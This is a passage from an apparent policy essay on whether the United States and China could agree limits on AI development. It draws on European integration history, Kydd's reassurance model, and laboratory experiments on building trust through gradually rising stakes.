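Removing border checks inside the market then led governments to conclude that they needed common rules in the much more sensitive fields of visas, asylum and police cooperation. A state that stops checking passports at its internal frontiers depends on how its neighbours police the external ones, and a strict asylum policy achieves little if a refused applicant can move to a neighbouring country and apply again. This is the clearest functional spillover in the European record, and Niemann and Schmitter use it as their example of strong functional pressure. It also shows that integration could extend further into sensitive areas than a reader of Hoffmann in 1966 would have guessed, because control over who enters the country is close to the core of statehood.

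Currency is another traditional mark of sovereignty, and the euro had mixed causes. According to Schmitter, European monetary cooperation began to develop after an outside shock, President Nixon's decision in 1971 to end the dollar's link to gold. The single market added a functional reason. When money can move freely between countries, a government cannot both fix its exchange rate and choose its own interest rate, because investors will move their savings to wherever the return is higher. Many governments were in practice following the German central bank, and a shared bank would at least give them a vote. The members agreed on a single currency in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, soon after German unification gave France and Germany political reasons for closer ties. Britain and Denmark belonged to the same market but obtained exemptions, so the earlier agreement on the single market made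 the euro attractive but not necessary.

Defence is the field that matters most for AI limits, and national governments have kept most of the control over it. Under Security Action for Europe (SAFE), adopted in May 2025, the EU lends to its members for joint investment in arms production (European Commission, *SAFE*). SAFE is part of a €150 billion package. In October 2026 the Commission invited applications for a further €21.3 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU's €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). Nine countries asked for €12.1 billion, little more than half the amount available, and about three quarters of that would strengthen their own national defences (The Brussels Times, *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU's Security Action plan*, 2026).

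Proposals for common decision-making have advanced more slowly than the loans. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed an emergency consultation procedure and a European Security Council but gave no date or legal basis, according to Großwald's *Von der Leyen Proposes a European Article 4 and a Security Council* (2026). That month eleven members were still demanding an end to national vetoes on foreign policy, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). Bankingnews' *European Army* (2026) attributes renewed interest in a European army to doubts about whether American forces will stay, and lists national powers and legal hurdles among the obstacles. After more than seventy years of spillover, each government still decides whether its soldiers fight. Earlier integration supplied the budget, borrowing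 power and staff for these efforts, but the motive came from Russia's war in Ukraine and uncertainty about the United States.

### Three other explanations of the European record

A sceptic can accept that European integration succeeded but deny that it began with an easy issue. Coal was used to make steel, which went into guns and tanks. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* mentions regions that had long made munitions, and promises that war between France and Germany would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The High Authority's decisions would bind the governments, subject to appeal. The AI equivalent would be an international body with authority over both countries' advanced chips and data centres. Even a register of chips counts as hard in the earlier table of AI issues.

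This is a strong objection, but pooling was not equally hard for the two main parties. For West Germany, the alternative was continued foreign control, and the declaration says that the new authority would take account of the obligations still imposed on Germany. Equal supervision was therefore a gain over one-sided supervision. France gave up more on paper, but it could not expect to keep the one-sided controls forever. The plan demanded a great deal of both industries and still left both governments better off than they expected to be without it. Neither the United States nor China is under comparable foreign control that a joint authority could replace.

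Schuman called his proposal "one limited but decisive point". It was limited because it covered only two industries, and decisive because it gave a new authority binding powers over them. Advocates of easy-first diplomacy often cite Europe in support of starting small, and the European case does support starting with a small number of subjects. It is much weaker evidence for starting with agreements that change little, such as a shared glossary or a voluntary exchange of views.

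Another explanation for European integration is NATO and American power. The United States had joined the alliance in 1949, a year before Schuman spoke. Its troops protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union and also reassured France about Germany. Because the six relied on the United States for their security, they could bargain over tariffs and wheat without worrying that a richer partner would use its wealth to build an army and attack. In the earlier payoff tables, this means each could care about its own gains and largely ignore whether its partners gained more. The events of 1954 fit this account well, because governments that could not agree on a European army quickly agreed on German rearmament under NATO supervision.

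NATO doesn't fully explain European integration, since Britain and Norway had the same protection but stayed out of the Coal and Steel Community. Shared security allowed deep integration but wasn't enough to produce it. The present decade partly tests whether American protection made cooperation safe. If it did, doubts about that protection should either revive rivalry among Europeans or push them towards a common defence. The loans and proposals of 2025 and 2026 point to a common defence, though governments have so far been more willing to pool money than military command.

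Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* offers the best-known economic explanation of integration. It examines the main bargains from the negotiation of the Rome treaties to Maastricht. In his account, governments first decided what they wanted, based chiefly on the commercial interests of their own producers. They then bargained, and those that needed a deal least got better terms. Finally, they gave powers to common institutions so that their partners could not easily back out. He argues that Commission officials mattered little because governments could find and broker deals without them, and that even de Gaulle cared more about selling French farm products than about national grandeur.

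If Moravcsik is right, an early agreement does little to bring about a later one, and each comes when enough governments expect to gain from it. Haas argued that membership of the Coal and Steel Community changed how interest groups, and later governments, understood their own interests, and so what they expected to gain from later agreements. The German Social Democrats' change of position fits his view, but it also fits Moravcsik's, because West German exports boomed in the 1950s and the party's voters worked in the exporting factories. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether those exports depended on the earlier agreement, and they depended only slightly on the Coal and Steel Community. Haas's case is stronger for the single market, because many of the firms that lobbied for it in the 1980s had built their European business after the customs union. Commercial interest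 also does not easily explain the common asylum rules, which no exporter had asked for.

All three explanations leave some room for spillover. It seems to have worked best from the 1960s to the 1990s, in economic and related policies, among allies whose companies were already trading heavily with each other. There is little sign of it in defence, or at the start of integration, when Europe made its deepest break with the past.

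### Does any of this apply to the United States and China?

The first requirement is a task that works badly until governments take on another. Some of the easy AI agreements meet it. An official who receives a warning through an incident channel needs to know how serious the incident is, so the two sides would soon want a common severity scale. To apply the scale they would have to test systems in similar ways, which could lead them to exchange evaluation methods. Spillover probably ends around there. A coal market could not work well without fair transport rates, but an incident channel can work well while both countries train ever more capable models.

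The links from hard issues to easy ones are stronger. A cap on training computation would be useless without a definition of training, a way to count chips, and rules for computing power rented abroad, so governments that agreed on a cap would have to settle these issues too. Applied to AI, functional spillover may therefore support the hard-first strategy more than the easy-first one. The Coal and Steel Community also began with a binding authority and left the detailed rules for later.

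Interest groups are the second requirement. Niemann and Schmitter note that the theory presumes developed, diversified economies and democratic politics, where businesses and unions can organise freely and press their governments. American technology companies can do this, but China's ruling party does not let Chinese companies form independent coalitions with foreigners. What companies would lobby for also matters. A chip maker that wants to sell to China has a reason to support better relations, but it would lose sales under a cap on training. The heads of several AI companies have called for slower development, as noted earlier, and they might lobby for limits. Nobody has yet built an organisation that connects them with Chinese counterparts and gives both sides a stake in the next agreement.

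Europe also had a court in Luxembourg. It mattered because companies and citizens could bring cases in their own national courts, which referred questions to it and applied its answers, so a government that wanted to ignore a ruling had to defy its own judges. Schmitter at first paid the court little attention but later gave it a major part in the growth of European authority. The United States and China have no such court for AI and are very unlikely to create one. Their dialogue also has no common staff. A small permanent secretariat would be the easiest to add of the things Haas considered important, and it could keep technical work moving between summits. But its proposals for package deals would have little effect unless both governments wanted to hear them, as Hallstein discovered in Europe.

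Shared security is the condition furthest from being met. France and West Germany had a common enemy and a common protector. The United States and China have no such protector, and each plans its forces largely with the other in mind. A gain in AI for one could threaten the other militarily, a worry that NATO had removed from bargaining over steel.

This could change if Washington and Beijing both came to fear an AI system that neither could control. Hoffmann allowed that quarrelling neighbours might still come to terms if they feared a threatening outsider, and such a system might give the two governments a common security interest without an alliance. They would have to believe in the danger at the same time, though, and fear it more than they fear each other's lead. The German Social Democrats' change of mind about trade is not much of a guide here, because it came in a decade of rising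 exports and American military protection.

Development limits are also a more modest goal than the one Haas had in mind. They require one enforceable treaty between two rivals, neither of which would have to shift its loyalty to a new political centre, so the lack of a European federation is no argument against them. The 1954 limits on German weapons are a closer comparison, since they restricted particular arms and came with inspections. West Germany accepted them because it wanted sovereignty and protection that only its future allies could provide. The coal and steel agreement did not make those allies willing to provide them.

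## What small acts of cooperation reveal about a rival

Spillover can work between governments that distrust each other, but advocates of the easy-first strategy usually also hope that small agreements will build trust. Testing that claim requires a definition of trust. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, as quoted in E-International Relations, defined it as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust is the belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation. On AI, the United States trusts China to the extent that it thinks China would prefer mutual restraint to restraint by the United States alone. Kydd treats this belief as a probability, so it can rise or fall a little at a time.

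Diplomats often use the word "trust" more loosely. Experts who meet every year learn which of their counterparts are competent and candid, and an American evaluator may come to rely on a Chinese colleague's account of a test. But that colleague does not decide whether China keeps to a limit on training, and may not know what its leaders intend. Trust between leaders bears more directly on that decision, but a leader can lose office or fail to control the army. In *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, Ku and Mitzen (2022) quote the political scientist Brian Rathbun's question of whether countries can trust each other at all, or only individual leaders can.

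Verification can replace trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a game theory study, equates trust with reduced monitoring. An agent watches its partner until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks less often. By that measure, a government that demands full inspections for the whole life of a treaty does not trust its partner, however well the treaty works. Each side may comply only because the other would probably catch any cheating.

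### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asked how two states that both want mutual restraint could discover this about each other, and he developed the answer in a 2005 book. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the model with two types of state. A trustworthy state likes mutual restraint best, as in the assurance game described earlier. An exploiter does best by cheating a partner that complies, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but can only guess the other's. In the first round, both states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate on a preliminary issue. Each sees what the other did and revises its guess, and then both choose simultaneously whether to cooperate on the main issue.

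A trustworthy state and an exploiter suffer equally if they show restraint and the other side cheats. But an exploiter that cooperates also gives up the gains from cheating, which a trustworthy state doesn't want. A trustworthy state may therefore risk a first step that an exploiter would not, which makes that step a costly signal of trustworthiness. According to Kydd, reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

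Suppose that mutual restraint on AI development is worth 3 to a trustworthy state, continued rivalry is worth 0, and holding back while its rival races ahead is worth −5. If *t* is the probability that the rival is trustworthy, restraint is worth 3*t* − 5(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only if *t* is above 62.5 per cent. The state initially puts *t* at 40 per cent, so it refuses to hold back.

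The rival now takes a small step. Suppose that 95 per cent of trustworthy rivals would take it, and that 90 per cent of exploiters would too, because it requires almost no sacrifice and makes them look cooperative. Out of 1,000 possible rivals, 400 are trustworthy and 380 of those take the step, along with 540 of the 600 exploiters. The state's confidence that its rival is trustworthy rises from 40 per cent to 380 out of 920, or about 41 per cent. If the step required enough sacrifice that only 20 per cent of exploiters would take it, 120 exploiters would take it alongside the 380 trustworthy rivals, and confidence would rise to 76 per cent. One step is enough in this example as long as no more than 38 per cent of exploiters would take it.

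It would take seventeen small steps to have the same effect, because each one multiplies the odds that the rival is trustworthy by only 95/90, and the odds have to become two and a half times as high. Even this is only true if each step is independent evidence, with an exploiter deciding afresh each time whether to cooperate. But a government that wants to look cooperative will take the second step for the same reason as the first. If each exploiter makes the decision only once, all seventeen steps together leave confidence at 41 per cent.

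A refusal is more informative than an acceptance. If the rival turns down the small step, confidence that it is trustworthy falls from 40 to 25 per cent, because so few trustworthy states would refuse. Small proposals are therefore more useful for detecting a rival that won't even pretend to cooperate than for identifying a sincere one.

### The size of the first step

The model also indicates roughly how large the first step must be. Suppose, in the same example, that a trustworthy state gains nothing by cheating, while an exploiter gets 3 from cheating a partner that complies and 2 from mutual restraint. The preliminary issue has the same payoffs, scaled down. If each side puts the chance that the other is trustworthy at 40 per cent, a first step separates the two types completely only when its stakes are between 35 and 67 per cent of those of the main issue. Below that range, an exploiter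 will cooperate now in order to cheat later, and above it, even a trustworthy state will find the risk too great. A shared glossary is probably too minor to fall within this range when the main issue is a treaty on AI development.

When trust is only 10 per cent, the step can be much smaller, because an exploiter that pretends to be friendly will probably not find a partner worth deceiving. But the range of suitable sizes is then very narrow, from 6.5 to 7.1 per cent of the main stakes, and diplomats would be lucky to choose one within it.

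Yoder and Haynes report Kydd's conclusion that a suitable first step exists however little the two states trust each other. In their illustrative payoffs, an exploiter gains no more by cheating than a trustworthy state gains from mutual restraint. But if cheating is worth 6 instead of 3 in the example above, no first step fully separates the types once trust falls below one third. If it is worth 11 or more, no first step does so even when trust is 40 per cent. An exploiter with that much to gain will risk as much as a trustworthy state to keep the relationship going, so Kydd's condition fails. A decisive lead in AI could be worth that much.

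Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random, assigned each a type, and told them only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. After the first round, players earned 50 cents for guessing their partner's type correctly. When the first round's stakes were a fifth of the second's, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When the first round's stakes were double the second's, they made nearly 85 per cent. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were trustworthy, so a cooperative move at the lower stakes was weak evidence of trustworthiness.

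Reassurance still failed more often than the model predicts. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first round's stakes were 60 per cent of the second's, but even then only slightly more than 40 per cent of them cooperated in the second round. At the lowest level of starting trust, between 60 and 80 per cent of such pairs failed even with stakes in the middle range. This was partly because some trustworthy players were too pessimistic and refused to cooperate in the first round when cooperating was in their interest. They later guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that diplomats may reason better than students playing for a dollar. But the students knew the exact odds that their partner was trustworthy and saw exactly what that partner had done, and governments can't count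 on having such information.

### Seven steps on AI

The same calculation works for agreements on AI. The percentages in this table are guesses, and the last column again starts from a confidence of 40 per cent.

| Step by the rival | Trustworthy rivals that would take it | Exploiters that would take it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a shared glossary | 99% | 99% | 40% |
| Opens an incident channel | 95% | 90% | 41% |
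| Uses the channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Discloses the result of a test it chose itself | 90% | 80% | 43% |
| Discloses the result of a test the other side chose, run on its best model | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Admits inspectors to one data centre of its choice | 70% | 50% | 48% |
| Admits inspectors to any data centre they name | 50% | 10% | 77% |

Governments learn nothing about each other's intentions from agreeing on a shared glossary, and little from opening a channel for reporting incidents. They could learn more later if one of them used the channel to admit a failure that the other would not have discovered. That depends on an accident, so nobody can schedule it as the next stage of a trust-building plan.

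Test results and inspections reveal more when the other side chooses the test or the site. A developer that picks its own test can publish a flattering score, and a state that picks the site can show inspectors an ordinary data centre while it trains its best model elsewhere. But giving the other side the choice also puts off trustworthy states with secrets to protect. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report on costly signals in AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns of this tension between transparency and security. By the guesses in the table, refusing to open all sites to inspectors lowers confidence to 27 per cent, about the same as refusing to open an incident channel, although inspections demand far more. Inspectors may also find a breach, so inspections are useful whatever they reveal about intentions.

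Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, nevertheless recommends starting with steps that are politically easy at home. In this brief for the Toda Peace Institute, she wants each government to take such steps unilaterally, typically with the stronger one going first, so that harder steps become possible later. Most of the easier steps on her list require little more than a statement by a leader, and in Kydd's model a rival has little reason to believe such statements. Her better point is that the same step can be harder for one side than for the other. She rates an attempt to agree on military uses of AI as politically difficult for Washington, where it would cut against years of export controls and expose the president to charges of going soft. She rates talks on the subject as easy for Beijing, so an American offer should reveal more than a Chinese one.

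*Getting Your Message Across*, a Boston College dissertation, argues that policymakers believe an adversary's reassurances when its leaders have put their own political position at risk. But President Trump reached the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions in the same week that his Commerce Department moved to tighten chip controls, so he avoided much of the political risk that Freeman had in mind. Xi, who faces no competitive election, would find it harder to take such a risk visibly.

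A state can also signal good intentions through concessions at home, which its rival has less opportunity to exploit. Between 1985 and 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate. These steps raised Western trust, and Washington could do little to exploit them. A government that forced its own AI companies to publish failed safety tests might gain some trust in the same way. This would be weaker evidence of good intentions, since the government might only want tighter control over those companies.

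### Costs that an exploiter would also pay

A step can require a large sacrifice without being a good signal of a country's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about one country's promise on how it would use a lead, rather than a mutual limit on development, but a country that plans to exploit its rivals' trust has the same reason to pretend in both cases.

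Patell and Guest argue that spending money now, or committing to regular payments whatever happens later, would not distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Both would want to keep rivals from attacking before the technology was ready. The aggressive state would gain more from the delay, so it would pay, wait and then break its promise. A public pledge is better in principle because a state is penalized only if it breaks its word. However, voters might not punish a president for cheating an adversary if the country gained by it, and other governments would be much less able to retaliate against a state with overwhelming superiority. They see more promise in escrow, where a state deposits assets and recovers them only if it keeps its promise. The deposit would have to be worth more than the state could gain by breaking the promise, which could be an enormous amount.

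Intentions can also change after the signal, because new leaders take office or because power changes what the current ones want. Suppose the costly step in the worked example has raised confidence to 76 per cent, but each year a trustworthy government has a one in ten chance of turning into an exploiter. After two years without new evidence, confidence falls back below 62.5 per cent. Regular contact that demands little of either side therefore has a purpose that the two-round model leaves out. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk, but they think continuing diplomacy provides some evidence that aims have not changed.

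They also point out that a rival may not need complete reassurance. In the worked example, if confidence began at 60 per cent instead of 40, two independent easy steps would be just enough to cross the threshold. Small agreements can therefore be enough for states that already almost trust each other, but neither Xiao nor MacCarthy and Schonander describe Washington and Beijing that way.

### Missed chances, leaders' bonds and changed interests

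Kydd assumes that states update their beliefs sensibly when they see a costly signal. In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson gives reasons to doubt this. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union missed many opportunities to control the arms race because neither trusted the other, although their goals were often complementary and an agreement should have been attainable. The first of the five possible turning points she studies is the two years after Stalin's death in 1953. In April 1953, President Eisenhower asked Moscow for deeds that would prove its sincerity, and gave an Austrian treaty as one example. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1955 and withdrew its troops from Austria, but Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, treated this as proof that Western firmness was working.

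Dulles's reading shows how a sacrifice can lose its value as a signal. If he thought that even an exploiter would have left Austria under enough pressure, say 80 per cent of the time, the withdrawal should have raised his confidence in the Soviets only from 40 to 44 per cent. American officials today could likewise attribute Chinese restraint on AI to chip controls, and if they were wrong, they could not tell from the restraint alone.

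Larson's argument has mixed implications for the order of negotiations. If mistrust blocked agreements that both sides wanted, reducing mistrust is very valuable. But she also thinks substantial agreements were achievable at the time, which is a reason to propose one when the chance arises instead of using that chance for preliminaries. Her case depends on what Soviet leaders would have accepted, which nobody can observe directly.

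Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations at the University of Birmingham, thinks the missing element is personal contact between leaders. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that leaders of enemy states can form a bond by meeting face to face, and that a new relationship of trust can grow from it. He explains in *University of Birmingham's Trust in Face-to-Face Diplomacy* that the process starts with empathy. Such a bond could make a leader more willing to believe a costly signal that he would otherwise explain away. It might even replace the signal, if leaders can judge sincerity in person.

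His main successful case is the relationship between Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev. His other cases are the talks between the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, in 1998 and 1999, and the failed exchanges between Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who never met. *H-Diplo's Roundtable XI-4*, a discussion of the book among scholars, notes that only one of the three produced both bonded trust and an agreement. Vajpayee travelled to Lahore in February 1999 to meet Sharif, but nothing he had learned about Sharif let him predict what Pakistan's generals would do. By May, Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and the two armies were fighting in Kargil.

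Reagan and Gorbachev are not a clean test either, because Gorbachev also made large, visible concessions, which are Kydd's main example. The summits may have helped Reagan interpret the concessions, or the concessions may have made the summits friendly. Ku and Mitzen add that Reagan and Gorbachev's first meeting, in Geneva in 1985, reassured the public because people saw two states coming to terms as well as two men. They argue that trust between leaders may be destabilising where the institutions behind them have weakened. A limit on AI that depended on the friendship between Trump and Xi might not survive either man's departure from office.

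The analysis so far assumes that contact only reveals what a rival already wants. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) instead models how one state's treatment of another can change the other's preferences. This gives a benign state another reason to cooperate first, and it may even keep cooperating after an unfriendly response in the hope of making its rival more cooperative. Haas made a related claim about European interest groups. In the worked example, if contact turned one exploiter in ten into a trustworthy state each year, and none changed back, confidence would pass 62.5 per cent in the fifth year without any costly signal.

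If contact had this effect, it would be a strong argument for starting with easy agreements, since even a meeting about terminology could do some good. But the rate of one in ten is invented, and two benign states can still come into conflict in the same model. The model's conclusions bear on the American policy of engagement with China, which still left the two countries as rivals after decades of trade, study and investment. An AI dialogue would bring together a few dozen officials and technical experts, so it is far less likely to change what either leadership wants.

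## Starting small in game theory and in the laboratory

Kydd's model gives two states that doubt each other only one preliminary round before the main issue. Real governments can take many steps, each riskier than the last, which is roughly what advocates of gradual diplomacy usually have in mind. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson modelled partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. The partners jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each then decides repeatedly whether to cooperate or betray the other.

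Small stakes limit what a state can lose. In the earlier example, the state gained 3 from mutual restraint and lost 5 if betrayed. With 40 per cent confidence in its rival, it would have lost 1.8 on average from full restraint. In a test at 5 per cent of the full stakes, it would lose only 0.09 on average. If every exploiter cheated in the test, the state could then move to full restraint with a partner it knew to be trustworthy. This gives it a 40 per cent chance of gaining 3, or 1.2 on average. Even a state with 1 per cent confidence would gain from a test at half a per cent of the full stakes. Watson reached a similar conclusion in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start.

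The calculation assumes that exploiters cheat in the test. An exploiter that expects full stakes right after the test would do better to cooperate during it and cheat later.

### How fast the stakes can rise

Suppose that at each stage, mutual restraint pays each state 1 for every unit at stake. A state that breaches gets 3 per unit once, after which cooperation ends and both get 0. A payoff one stage from now is worth only *d* times as much as the same payoff today, and the stakes grow at rate *g* per stage. For each unit now at stake, restraint by both sides for ever is worth

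1 + *d*(1 + *g*) + [*d*(1 + *g*)]² + …

Restraint is worth at least 3, the value of a breach, if *d*(1 + *g*) is at least 2/3. With *d* = 0.6 and constant stakes, restraint is worth only 2.5, so it fails. If the stakes grow by 20 per cent a stage, it is worth about 3.6 and holds. The minimum growth rate for restraint to hold is just over 11 per cent. Rising stakes help because they increase the value of future cooperation relative to what a state could gain from a breach today.

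Unfortunately, the same growth gives an exploiter a reason to wait. If its partner will show restraint until it sees a breach, an exploiter can take 3 now, or take 1 now and breach at the next stage. Waiting is worth 1 + 3*d*(1 + *g*). At 5 per cent growth, that is 2.89, so the exploiter cheats immediately, while stakes are low. At 20 per cent growth, it is 3.16, so the exploiter waits. But stakes cannot grow for ever, and when they level off, waiting is worth only 2.8 and the exploiter cheats at full stakes. A slow schedule therefore exposes exploiters early. Under a fast one, they behave well until stakes stop growing, so a spotless record is weak evidence of what a rival will do at full stakes.

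If stakes grow by 10 per cent at each stage, they take 49 stages to increase a hundredfold, or about twelve years if each stage lasts three months. Such a slow schedule is also hard to stick to. Once a rival has passed the first small test, both sides will want to skip ahead, and an exploiter that foresees this will pass the test. In the best equilibria of Watson's 2002 paper, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. Watson contrasts this with his 1999 result, which has to satisfy a strong condition on renegotiation.

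A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, applies the idea to treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. It notes that huge agreements made quickly are rare, and that starting small may induce a party with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat early. For AI, this would mean starting with agreements that offer a state at least a small gain from cheating, so a glossary would not work.

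### A last stage that both sides can see

Now suppose that both states know the tenth stage will decide their rivalry, because a state that breaks the agreement then will gain a lead that the other can never answer. If the stakes start at 1 and grow by 20 per cent per stage, they reach about 5.2 by the tenth. Restraint then yields 5.2 and a breach yields 15.5, with no later stage in which to punish a breach, so both states breach. At the ninth stage, each knows that cooperation is about to end anyway. Restraint yields 4.3 and a breach yields 12.9, so both breach then too. The same reasoning applies at the eighth stage and at every stage back to the first. Two states that could have cooperated indefinitely therefore never start, whatever the growth rate.

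Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) make a related point in *Building trust*. When a game has a known end, less of the relationship remains after each period, so partners generally have less and less reason to raise the stakes.

Governments do not know when, or whether, AI will produce a decisive lead. That uncertainty helps sustain restraint, but with *d* = 0.6 and 20 per cent growth, restraint survives only if the chance that each stage is the last stays below about 7 per cent. If each stage lasted a year, a leader who thought the race had a one in ten chance of ending each year would breach the agreement.

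A cap that held both countries' systems below the decisive level would prevent the last stage. Each country would then risk losing future cooperation if it cheated, so the cap would be easier to keep than the steps leading up to it. This is a reason to negotiate the cap early, although the two governments would still need some way to enforce it.

The unravelling also depends on each side being certain that the other cares only about its own payoff. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt about this can sustain cooperation for much of a game with a known end, because even a selfish player then has a reason to protect a reputation for cooperating. Experiments can test how far this holds for real people.

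### Raising the stakes in the laboratory

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested a two-stage prisoner's dilemma. They matched 110 students at the University of Wisconsin in 1,100 pairings, and no two students met more than once. At each stage, a player could pull some points towards himself or push three times as many to his partner. The points available to pull added up to ten over the two stages, but the computer varied the split between stages.

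| Share of stakes in stage two | Cooperation in stage one | Cooperation in stage two | Average joint earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 100% | nothing at stake | 10.5% | 24.2 |

Pairs earned most when the second stage was somewhat larger than the first. Andreoni and Samuelson put the best size for the second stage at 1.5 to 2 times that of the first. So starting small helped, but the best first stage was not very small, and two equal stages did almost as well.

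The table's results are less encouraging for the stage with the larger stakes. At the best division, about 70 per cent of the gain over constant cheating came from cooperation in the smaller first stage. When the first stage was tiny, most players cooperated in it and then cheated in the second. Their rate of cooperation in the second stage, 8 per cent, was no higher than that of players who had no meaningful first stage. In games with something at stake in both stages, both players cooperated in the first stage 232 times. In the second stage of those games, both cooperated again in only 26 and both cheated in 127. Cooperation also declined with experience, from 34 per cent of all choices over the whole experiment to 26 per cent in the last ten of the twenty games.

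Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008), in *Incremental approaches to establishing trust*, let one player invest in another in increasing steps. They compared this with a single investment, steps that could only get smaller, and steps of any size. The results were mixed, but repeated investment broadly produced more cooperation than a single one, and players who could choose seemed to prefer building up gradually. That preference may explain why gradual diplomacy appeals to so many people, but it is not evidence that gradual diplomacy works better.

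The clearest success for gradualism comes from a game in which nobody can gain by cheating. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, into groups of four. In each period, every member received 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed stake to a common project. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their stake. A player who expected the others to give therefore did best by giving too, as in the assurance game described earlier.

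All groups played their last six periods at a high stake, usually 14 points. Some started at that stake, others played six periods at 2 points and then jumped to it, and for the rest the stake rose by 2 points each period. In the seventh period, when all groups faced the same stake, 67 per cent of the groups whose stake had risen gradually succeeded, compared with 33 per cent of those that jumped and 17 per cent of those that started high. The difference between jumping and starting high was not statistically significant.

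About 70 per cent of the groups that jumped had succeeded at the low stake. When the stake rose sevenfold, individual contributions fell by only about 15 percentage points, but one nervous member was enough to make a project fail. Plans for US–China talks that put years of work on terminology before a cap on training resemble this jump more than the steady climb. To follow the successful pattern, diplomats would need a series of intermediate agreements, each slightly more demanding than the last.

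Ye and colleagues also found that groups that failed in one period succeeded in the next less than 20 per cent of the time. If the United States and China both want restraint and mistrust is the only obstacle, a failed attempt at a large agreement could do lasting damage, which is a reason not to start with the hardest issue. But the players could not talk, and learned only that somebody had held back, not who or how many. Diplomats can usually find out why a negotiation failed and try again.

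Gradualism can also waste time. Kartal and colleagues studied a trust game with no fixed end, in which one player chose how much to trust and the other either returned the trust or kept the money. They compared it with a version that offered only full trust or none. The gradual version raised joint earnings in just one of four comparisons, where trusting paid relatively little and three of the eight possible partners were computers programmed always to cheat. In the other three, it made no difference or reduced joint earnings, because players spent time at low stakes with partners they could have trusted fully from the start. Washington and Beijing are probably closer to the case with many cheats, but the other three show that a cautious start can sacrifice some of the gains from cooperation even when it succeeds.

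### Does success carry over to a different game?

All these experiments changed the stakes within a single game. The easy-first strategy is usually harder, because governments would first solve a coordination problem, such as agreeing on a severity scale, and then use that success to help solve a collaboration problem. *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez 2000) tested almost exactly this kind of transfer.

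In their coordination game, two players each picked a number from one to seven. Both earned $1.30 if both picked seven and $0.70 if both picked one. A player who picked seven while the partner picked one got only $0.10. High numbers were risky, but a player who expected the partner to pick seven did best by also picking seven. In the prisoner's dilemma that followed, the players again picked numbers from one to seven, but each step up cost a player 10 cents and gave the partner 20. Both earned $2.10 if both picked seven and $1.50 if both picked one. If one player picked one and the other picked seven, the first earned $2.70 and the second earned $0.90.

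Players did not learn who their partner was. Some pairs played five periods of the coordination game and then five of the prisoner's dilemma, while control pairs played the prisoner's dilemma in both halves. Camerer and Knez gave other pairs a prisoner's dilemma with only three numbers, to test whether the carry-over depended on the games looking alike. Its payoffs matched those for one, four and seven in the longer version, so only the range of choices and the labels differed. The table gives the share of players who made the most cooperative choice in the second half.

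| First half | Second half | First period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | Dilemma with seven numbers | 71% | 38% |
| Dilemma with seven numbers | Same again | 30% | 10% |
| Coordination game | Dilemma with three numbers | 50% | 18% |
| Dilemma with three numbers | Same again | 42% | 38% |

With seven numbers, the effect was very large by the standards of such experiments. Only 15 per cent of the control group had cooperated fully when they first encountered the dilemma. The players who had come from the coordination game were also doing more than repeating a habit, because their shared success had changed what they expected of each other. Before the dilemma began, 20 of these 24 players guessed that their partner would pick seven.

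With three numbers, most of the effect disappeared. The difference in the first period was not statistically significant, and by the last period the control group was cooperating more. Camerer and Knez concluded that transfer works best between games that look alike, and that similar payoffs are not enough. They pointed out that when companies send employees rock climbing to build trust, the exercise may be too unlike office work for the trust to carry over.

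Their evidence on similarity is weaker than it appears in the table, however. The control group for the three-number game came from Caltech, while all the other pairs were from the University of Chicago. Caltech students may have been more cooperative, in which case the comparison understates how much carried over. The groups were also small, with 20 to 24 players each.

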